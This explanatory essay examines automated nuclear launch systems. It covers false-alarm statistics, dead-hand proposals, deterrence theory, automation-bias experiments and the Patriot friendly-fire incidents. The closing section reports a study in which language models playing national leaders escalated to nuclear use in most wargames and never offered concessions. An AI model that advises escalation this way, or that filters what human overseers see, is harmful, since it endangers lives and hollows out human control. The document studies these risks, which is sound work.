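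The reassuring accounts may all be right about the systems that existed. But they depend on officers who doubted their screens and on further decisions that had to follow a warning. A machine that fired on warning would remove both. The scholar Scott Sagan adds that the American alarms happened at fairly lucky moments. He argues that if one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, more nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse.

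### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate system would give mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. An alarm here means a report convincing enough to make an automatic system fire. Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose for illustration that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once a century.

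Over 100,000 years there would be about 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its 1,099 alarms would be real. In general, if *a* is the yearly chance of an attack, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the yearly rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is *ad* / (*ad* + *f*). For that chance to reach 99 percent in this example, the system could give only one false alarm for every 99 real ones, or one in 100,000 years.

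| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of at least one mistaken launch in 40 years if every alarm fires |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 9% | 33% |
| One in 1,000 years | 50% | 4% |
| One in 10,000 years | 91% | 0.4% |
| One in 100,000 years | 99% | 0.04% |

If two rival states each had a system that averaged one false alarm a century, and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 40 years would be 55 percent.

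A government might switch the system on only in a crisis, when a real attack is more likely. Suppose the chance of an attack in one bad month is 1 percent. If false alarms still came once a century, an alarm that month would have a 92 percent chance of being real. That is a fair argument for limiting the system to crises. But a crisis also brings missile tests, jamming and hurried repairs. If these made false alarms ten times as common, that chance would fall to 54 percent.

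If a person has to approve each launch and independently rejects 90 percent of false alarms, the 40-year risk in the table's first row falls from 33 percent to 4 percent. If the person rejects only 45 percent, perhaps because people tend to trust a machine's output, the risk is still 20 percent. Independence matters a great deal because someone who sees only the warning display has much less to go on than the officers in 1979 and 1980, who could compare the false display with data from the sensors.

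A human check can also reject real attacks. If it rejects 10 percent of them, the share of attacks the country answers falls from 99 percent to 89 percent. After June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. The check would not make a launch safe, either. If it rejected 90 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real ones, only 47 percent of the alarms that passed would be real.

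### Why nobody could prove the system accurate enough

To be 95 percent confident that false alarms come no more often than once in 100,000 years, engineers would need about 300,000 years of operation without one. Fifty identical systems running side by side would take 6,000 years to accumulate that record. No warning network has existed for a century, so the evidence would have to come from simulations or reasoning about the design.

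Engineers can easily test how well software tells a rocket from a forest fire, because satellites detect many real launches, from missile tests to space flights. Judging whether a launch is part of a nuclear attack is a separate task, and engineers can't test it against a real attack because no warning system has ever recorded one.

Simulated attacks can fill the gap only with what their makers expect. The 1979 alarm was itself a simulated attack, so a program trained on similar simulations and fed the same display data might well have scored it as genuine. Petrov assumed that a real attack would involve many missiles. If programmers had built the same assumption into a training set, the software might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a small, real strike aimed at the leadership.

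Simulations also leave out causes that nobody has thought of. The known false alarms came from a test scenario, a chip, unusual lighting and a commander showing off his equipment, and the repairs after each alarm mostly addressed its particular cause. NORAD built a separate test center for $16 million after the 1979 alarm and changed its message format after the 1980 one. In 1985 GAO found that false events had not stopped. By 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, making it large enough to contain many other faults.

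An accurate test also needs realistic conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing such software with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and on data like those it would process in use. Those data may be highly secret, which would keep most outside researchers from checking the results.

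Even a perfect record might not predict performance in a war, because ordinary reliability figures assume that faults occur by chance, while an opponent would try to cause them at a moment of its choosing. An enemy could use the same methods that deceive target-recognition software, and the Federation warns that tampered code could also carry hidden flaws. The enemy might want to hide an attack, or a third country might want to fake one so that two rivals fought each other. Long before neural networks, Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the system just before a real attack to confuse the officers.

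### Whether AI could cut the false alarms

Supporters of AI in warning systems reply that software could remove many of these errors. Agahi suggests the software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, or spot unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. The historical cases support this. Software that compared the NORAD messages with the sensor data would have rejected the June 1980 false alarm within seconds, and would probably have rejected the 1979 one too. Better image processing might have recognized the lighting problem in 1983.

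Much of that would not have needed AI. A short program could compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data. The difficulty was that nobody required this comparison until after June 1980, when SAC told its duty officers to make it, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

Better recognition would help less when a system identifies an object correctly but misinterprets its purpose. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket that Norway had launched to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had given notice, but according to Podvig, the radar's operators probably never received it. A program could have identified and tracked the rocket perfectly without any information about why it was launched. Agahi likewise doubts that AI could interpret the political and military context of a launch. She cites the February 2026 conventional strike on a school in Minab,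 Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks would also remain, though better software eases it. Hart and Goldwater described it as a continuing problem for the satellites of 1980.

Suppose AI cut false alarms tenfold, to one in 1,000 years, with no loss of detection. Half of all alarms would still be false. With automatic firing, the risk of a mistaken launch over 40 years would be 4 percent, the same as with the older system and a good human check. Combining the AI with a human check would lower the risk to 0.4 percent if the check stayed as good, but it might get worse. Petrov doubted his computer partly because of its poor record, and an officer who had never seen a false alarm would have less reason to doubt. Still, a country can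 use the better software and keep the human decision, so fewer false alarms are a reason to use AI in the warning center but not, on their own, a reason to let it fire.

### What one mistaken launch could lead to

A system that fires on warning would probably launch many missiles together, and nobody could call them back. The other country's sensors would detect a real attack, and its leaders would have half an hour or less to decide whether to believe a phone call saying the launch was an accident. If they also had a machine that fired on warning, it would fire in response to a correct alarm.

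A very small launch might still not start a war. A Soviet defense official told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Most governments would probably not show the same restraint toward dozens of warheads.

The damage would depend mostly on the size of the resulting war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, proposes four cases for researchers to model: one detonation, 150 warheads between regional powers, 400 in a moderate exchange, and 2,000 between major powers. It describes the use of about half of states' weapons as more realistic than the use of all of them, which some earlier studies assumed. Blast, heat and radiation would kill people near the targets in every case. Scientists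 disagree about how far the harm would spread to countries that took no part.

Burning cities produce soot. If enough of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years and cool the whole planet, an effect called nuclear winter. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that some researchers have found that a war between Russia and the United States could cool the planet as much as the last ice age did. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people, and that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion. These estimates are for severe cases and depend on how much soot the fires send up.

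Scientists disagree about that amount. Ross reports that university and civilian government researchers generally expect severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. He suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced the scientists' judgment. He may be right, but the physics of the fires would still be uncertain. The National Academies found it to be among the least certain parts of the problem. Nobody knows how much of a concrete-and-steel city would burn, how high the smoke would rise or how quickly rain would remove it.

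The National Academies did no modeling of their own, did not match their four cases to particular outcomes, and left out radioactive fallout. They concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the explosions to the fires, the climate, the harvests, and the response of governments and markets. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027, the UN's first on the subject since 1988.

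## Why a state might want automatic firing

Supporters of automatic firing argue that a country can bring on a nuclear war by seeming unable or unwilling to retaliate. An enemy may decide to attack if it thinks it can kill the country's leaders before they give an order, or that the survivors would lose their nerve. Supporters say an enemy that knew a machine was sure to fire back could not count on either, so the machine would never have to fire.

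A state might want automatic firing because its leaders could be unable or unwilling to retaliate. The American proposals for an automatic system mostly concern leaders who have no time to respond or are already dead. The American economist Thomas Schelling had earlier considered leaders who could respond but might choose not to.

### The American proposals

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) makes the best-known case for an American automatic firing system. It first argues that the time to respond to an attack has shrunk. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States, while ballistic missiles need half an hour or less. A RAND engineer quoted in the paper says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take winding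 routes, and one Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. An enemy could use such weapons to destroy command posts and communication links before its main attack.

Lowther and McGiffin consider four remedies, only the last of which uses AI. The United States could put its missiles on trucks and trains and plan to absorb the first strike, which would mean accepting many American deaths. It could strike first once intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they call "antithetical to American values". It could place fast weapons of its own near Russia and China to frighten them into arms control, which would fail if either refused to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that detects an attack, picks a response from those the president has already approved, and directs the forces to carry it out. They are more tentative than their title suggests, writing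 that the United States "may need" such a system, that AI is "no panacea", and that their main concern is not which remedy the country chooses.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) proposes a system with a manual and an automatic mode. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the warning and show the president the response already chosen. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorize the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary.

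The proposal identifies a real weakness, which is that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises and so would face the decision without having practiced it. Someone who had spent hours on the options in peacetime would probably choose better, but manual mode and ordinary rehearsals would also provide that benefit.

Automatic mode is faster and can act after the president has died, but it suits the danger Lowther and McGiffin describe less well than it first seems. The system would be in manual mode if a surprise attack came in peacetime. If the algorithms disagreed during a six-minute attack, the people who stepped in would have even less time than they do now. The system would also fire when it detected incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter requires nuclear explosions first, so a convincing false alarm could set it off. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch many errors, but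 they might well agree on a false alarm if they all received the same false data, as the warning centers did in 1979.

In automatic mode, the software in Lowther and McGiffin's design judges whether an attack is under way and fires if it concludes that one is. This is automatic firing at human-chosen targets, though Lowther and McGiffin say the design avoids giving AI "decision-making authority" because the president has chosen every response.

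### Whether new weapons leave less time

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons hardly change warning time. Avangard, a glide vehicle that a large missile carries up and releases, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary warhead, so leaders would have more time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues instead that glide weapons get much closer before anyone detects them, leaving less than ten minutes to decide.

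Infrared satellites would detect the launch of a missile carrying a hypersonic glider, as they would any other large launch. But the glider then flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars pick it up later. Leaders would get the first report as early as they do today, but the radar confirmation would come later. A machine could save time by firing on the first report without waiting for that confirmation.

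Cruise missiles are hard to detect because their launches give off little heat and the missiles are difficult to pick up on radar. Faster software can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. O'Brien also points out that submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades.

The six-minute figure matters most for the leadership. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 540 kilometers in six minutes. That is far enough to reach Washington from a submarine in the Atlantic, but not the American missile silos, which are farther inland. The attack might kill the president and leave the missiles intact, and retaliation would then depend on whether anyone else could order it. O'Brien lists cheaper ways to keep retaliation possible while leaving the decision to a person, such as mobile command posts, mid-air refueling for the president's aircraft,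 and letters of last resort for submarine captains.

The United States also always has missile submarines at sea, which would survive such an attack. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that an order has to reach the submarines, and that they fear an attack on the communication links. But because the submarines can wait for days, they need a surviving link or instructions on board more than they need a computer that decides in seconds.

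### Making a threat believable

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that people expect a country to defend its own territory, even when the defense is hopeless. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had checked the calculations first. A threat to go to war over someone else's territory is harder to believe, so the country making it has to "keep it from sounding like a bluff".

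One way to make a threat believable is to give up the option of backing down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. American troops in Western Europe served a similar purpose during the Cold War. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes on Schelling's ideas, explains that a Soviet invasion would have killed so many of these troops that the United States would have had to fight, even if it cared little for Europe.

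Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the person making the threat gives up only part of the choice over whether to carry it out. For example, two mountain climbers share a rope, and one wants something from the other. He can't believably threaten to jump, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

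A computer could commit a state to firing more firmly than public threats, missiles on high alert or launch authority for junior officers, because a program launches when its conditions are met, whatever the consequences. The other methods still rely on a person to fire, and that person may decide at the last moment that firing would be suicidal.

How much automatic firing helps deter an attack depends on how believable the threat of retaliation already was. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* if nobody retaliated and lose *L* if someone did, and thinks the chance of retaliation is *p*. Attacking makes sense only if (1 − *p*)*G* is larger than *pL*, so *p* must be below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss would be 49 times the gain, a 2 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack.

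Few attackers would be 98 percent sure that a country would not retaliate if its cities were destroyed. If the country's forces and leaders can survive an attack, a machine that raised the chance of retaliation from 80 to 95 percent would therefore change very little. But there might be only a 1 percent chance that a country would carry out a threat to use nuclear weapons over a third country, and a machine that raised that chance to 10 percent could change the outcome. Automatic firing is thus more useful for threats that would otherwise sound like bluffs, including an aggressor's threats.

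Schelling himself did not conclude that machines should control nuclear weapons. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article about accidental war, he wanted forces that could survive an attack and respond "with care, control, and sensitivity". He thought such forces would also reduce the danger of false alarms.

### Testing the idea on the British public and Parliament

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, *International Organization*, 2026) tests whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025), gives more of the results.

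The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. The threat came in three versions:

- **Ambiguous:** Putin issues the warning without mentioning nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit:** He says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. He keeps control of the decision.
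- **Automated:** He makes the same nuclear threat, but says AI will launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In the last two versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 UK citizens. Everyone read the ambiguous version and then one of the other two, chosen at random. Automation raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points if NATO defied the threat, and the perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake by more than 13 points even if NATO complied. It also made people less willing to defy Putin. With automation, 20 percent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9 percent when he kept control. Still, support for defying him was between 42 and 47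 percent in each group.

Mentioning nuclear weapons had a large effect of its own. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia was more likely than not to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 percent did.

The 2023 wording stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant. The removed sentence may explain part of the 2023 result.

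In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament each read all three versions of the scenario, with the explicit and automated versions in random order. The table gives their average estimates.

| | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

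Automation did not significantly change either estimate, but support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when a machine would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people. The percentage comes from dividing answers on a seven-point scale into those that supported defying Putin and those that did not. In the earlier version, Schwartz and Horowitz reported that automation moved the average on the full scale by 0.18 points, less than half the 0.39 points from making the threat explicit.

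One puzzle in the public's answers is that automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about the same amount whether NATO defied the threat or complied. The extra risk from defying Putin therefore barely changed, so that risk alone gave people no new reason to back down. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in, or the idea of a machine in charge may have frightened them.

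Schwartz and Horowitz assigned the versions at random, so the first two studies are good evidence that the description of automation caused the differences in the answers. They are weaker evidence about a real crisis. The respondents had no advisers or allies to consult and faced no consequences, and most MPs would not make this decision. Respondents were also told that the system was real and switched on, which an actual opponent would find hardest to establish. Nobody asked whether Russian leaders would be willing to build or activate it.

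The imaginary machine in the experiments responds to a conventional attack by using nuclear weapons first, to protect an invasion, so the experiments did not test a dead hand. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a shorter article about the research, Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter "fundamentally *defensive*" and treat automated threats by an aggressor as a separate danger. They do not recommend that any state build such a system.

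### Proving that the system is on

A launch program is harder to show an opponent than the steering wheel that a driver throws out of the window in Schelling's game. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state that automates its forces but can't prove it is like a driver who tears out the wheel but can't throw it out. The state has given up its own flexibility without changing its opponent's behavior.

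To convince an opponent that it has an automatic firing system, a state could demonstrate the system in a test or announce it publicly. Schwartz and Horowitz think the opponent might be frightened even if it only partly believes the state. But a detailed demonstration would show an enemy what to jam or imitate, and a vague announcement is so easy to make that a state without such a system could make it too.

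According to former officers whose accounts Horowitz and colleagues cite, the Soviet Union intended Perimeter to influence its own leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, which makes no sense if its purpose was to frighten the United States.

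Assuring a leader that retaliation will follow an attack is a better argument for a dead hand than speed, because it addresses the danger of false alarms and holds even if the enemy has never heard of the system. But the argument applies only to a system that waits for explosions, and it doesn't require full automation, since officers in a deep bunker could give a leader much the same assurance.

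### Losing the power to stop

A threat to fire automatically is less convincing if a leader can cancel it. In the 2024 American proposal, the president can switch the system from manual to automatic, and presumably back again, so an adversary might expect the president to switch it back to manual under pressure. Removing the switch would make the threat more convincing, but then nobody could stop a launch after a false alarm or a ceasefire.

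The conditions for firing can also be much less clear than they sound in a political threat. In the Estonia scenario, the machine has to detect the "deployment of strike aircraft". NATO aircraft already patrol the Baltic region, and some of the interceptors can also drop bombs. A human commander could treat one of these aircraft as a patrol that had strayed, or call to ask. The software would need a rule to distinguish patrols from attacks, and a pilot who did not know the rule could start a nuclear war by turning in the wrong direction.

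If two rivals both gave up control, neither could back down. Schelling's game has a winner only when one driver keeps the steering wheel.

### States that doubt they could retaliate

These drawbacks are hard to justify for a government that already has a secure second strike. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states that fear losing the ability to retaliate are the most likely to adopt automatic firing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a discussion in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes the same prediction and adds that the type of government and its beliefs about accidents could also matter.

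The choice can look very different to two states. Suppose that suffering a nuclear attack and launching one by mistake would be equally disastrous for a state. Automatic firing would then make that state safer only if it prevented more attacks than it caused mistaken launches.

If a state with submarines at sea faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year, and automation would deter one in a hundred of those attacks, it would prevent an average of one attack every 100,000 years. To be worthwhile, the system would have to launch by mistake less often than that. If a state with a small, exposed force faces a 1 in 100 chance of attack each year, and automation would deter half of those attacks, the state would benefit from any system that launched by mistake less than once in 200 years. These numbers are invented, and a rival might respond to the system by planning an even larger first strike.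 The calculation also leaves out the people in the country that a mistaken launch would hit.

North Korea fits the second description best. It has a small arsenal and no proven missile submarine that could hide at sea for long, and South Korea openly plans to strike its leadership in a war. Under North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers would launch the strike, but it shows that the government is trying to make retaliation seem independent of its leader's survival.

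China's incentive to automate is less certain. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they feared a surprise strike that their sensors would not detect. Since then, China has greatly expanded its forces. Schwartz and Horowitz put its arsenal at roughly 600 warheads in 2026, on course for about 1,500 by 2035. A larger force is harder to destroy, which should weaken the incentive to automate.

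*Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. "Needs" seems too strong, since Russia also has submarines and mobile missiles. But O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons could destroy much of Russia's force and that missile defenses could stop the rest. Whether a state adopted automatic firing would depend on what its leaders feared, even if the fear was exaggerated. If new sensors ever made submarines easy to find, the United States, Britain and France would have more reason to worry too.

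### Whether any government would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely ever to delegate nuclear launch to a machine. Enemies could manipulate the data an AI system relies on, and there are no records of nuclear wars to train it on. Laws and agreements are also obstacles, although the article concedes that governments could change or ignore them. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that states have no agreed definitions or means of holding one another to account.

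AI Frontiers argues, mainly on political grounds, that leaders trust their own judgment and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed doing so, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

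This argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive and in contact with his forces. A dead hand takes over when the leader is dead or cut off, so he gives up much less control by activating it. A dictator who expects an enemy to kill him first might trust the machine more than his generals to carry out his wishes after his death. The Chinese procurement records are useful evidence, but a secret nuclear project would probably not appear in published requests.

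AI Frontiers also argues that armed forces need AI to find and strike moving targets but not to fight a nuclear war, because most nuclear targets are large and planners chose them in advance. This is a good reason to doubt that states will build machines that select nuclear targets. It does not count against automatic firing, which is easier when the targets are already fixed. An automatic firing system need not use AI, so the shortage of training data would not prevent a state from building one either.

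Soviet history gives some support to both sides. The military leadership reportedly rejected a fully automatic trigger, as AI Frontiers would predict, but only after other senior officials had approved it. And if Perimeter now has the automatic mode that Viktor Khalin described, Russia's leaders could decide to use it, perhaps in the middle of a war, without building anything new.

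## What human approval and human veto are worth

Most officials who favor AI in nuclear command say that a human will still make the final decision. The officers who handled the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 showed how much a human can contribute, but they could check the alarms against other evidence. Requiring human approval protects much less if software has already chosen what the person sees and the person has only a few minutes to decide.

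### How approval can become nominal

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, describes an extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. AI handles every step from the satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. A human is technically in the loop because nothing launches without the leader's approval. But the leader has only the system's output and therefore no independent way to check the recommendation.

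A more ordinary design could have much the same effect. Suppose satellites report thirty missiles heading for a country's silos, and software prepares the leader's screen. One radar has found nothing where the missiles should be, but the software gives this reading little weight because the radar has been unreliable. The screen shows only the combined result, a 94 percent chance that the attack is real. It lists three strike options below that, starting with the one the software ranks highest, and does not list waiting. The leader can still refuse to strike, but would be rejecting a 94 percent warning without knowing that one radar had found nothing.

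The leader could ask where the figure came from. An officer would then have to find the radar reading and explain why the software discounted it, which might take longer than the few minutes left. If the software is a neural network, the officer may not be able to explain it at all.

Human advisers also decide what a president hears and in what order, and can mislead a president. But a president can ask an officer why she is sure, and officers at another command post may disagree with her. If every post uses the same software, agreement between posts is much weaker evidence.

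Lin points out that governments have not defined "the loop" clearly. The loop includes the decision to launch, but may not include assessing the warning or recommending targets. A government could automate both and still truthfully say it keeps a human in the loop.

AI outside the nuclear system can also influence the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) calls this problem less understood than automated launch. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to analyze imagery with AI. He writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and that a very large number of ordinary military networks feed into them or could.

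An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports about an adversary's army, and the summary might wrongly state that missile units are leaving their bases. Officers assessing a satellite warning who saw this summary could take it as independent confirmation. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but it would miss a summary that an analyst wrote for another purpose and colleagues later copied into a nuclear assessment.

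Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. They argue that current systems could help start a nuclear war in this way, and by amplifying blind spots in human thinking and speeding up escalation. Designers therefore face a trade-off. A leader with nine minutes may be unable to use a screen that shows every sensor reading, but reducing the readings to one number hides the disagreements the leader most needs to know about.

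### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves to be trusted.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of airplanes and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the airplane hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

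After most answers, participants received a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

Participants switched their answers 23 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. People also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well in practice. Switching measures reliance on the advice rather than error, because about half the advice was correct.

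In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To separate errors from reasonable reliance, they looked at the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

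| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds when the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. By that measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public switched about equally often for both.

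The figure in the third row, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion, is probably too high. They counted about as many rounds as one would expect if the count included people who had agreed with the AI from the start and so had no reason to switch. They also caution that someone who keeps an answer may simply be confident in it.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that training can reduce automation bias. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent correct during practice against 52 percent for the public, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also students rather than serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and call for similar tests of mid-career and senior officers.

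Automation bias would probably be worse in a nuclear alert than in the experiment. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a leader would probably see the machine's assessment first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a good warning system would rarely be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

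Officers could reduce the bias by recording their own judgment from the raw sensor data before the software displays its assessment. This would use some of the time available for the decision, and it would work only if the officers could still read the raw data without the software.

People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that the ship could fire only if the crew and the computer both classified the aircraft as hostile would have saved the airliner. But under such a rule, either one could also block the response to a real attack.

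### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes and killed three airmen. People approved one of the shots, and an automatic system fired the other before anyone stopped it.

On March 23 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. The battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery received no reply to its electronic request for identification. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired because they believed a missile was coming at them. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which limited what the crew could learn from other units.

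Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the Patriot network displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. They add that the units routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The crew that fired on the Tornado chose to fire, but had little to go on besides the software's classification. In the second case, people could have kept the launchers on standby or turned off automatic mode, but they did not realize that making the launchers ready would start an attack.

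A nuclear launch would involve more senior people and usually more time, so these accidents are weak evidence of how often a leader would approve a false alarm. But the Patriot crews had a strong reason not to wait, since a real missile could have killed them. A leader who expects to lose the country's silos in nine minutes is under similar pressure.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

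Language models could also act as advisers, for example by drafting options for a commander. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models play the leaders of fictional countries and found that they tended to escalate conflicts. Those models are now obsolete. The 2026 news reports that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated wars refer to a newer study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*.

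Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. Twelve games had a stated deadline, and the other nine had none and could run for 40 turns.

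At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the combat zone, in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels of escalation.

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
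| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25 percent of the time.

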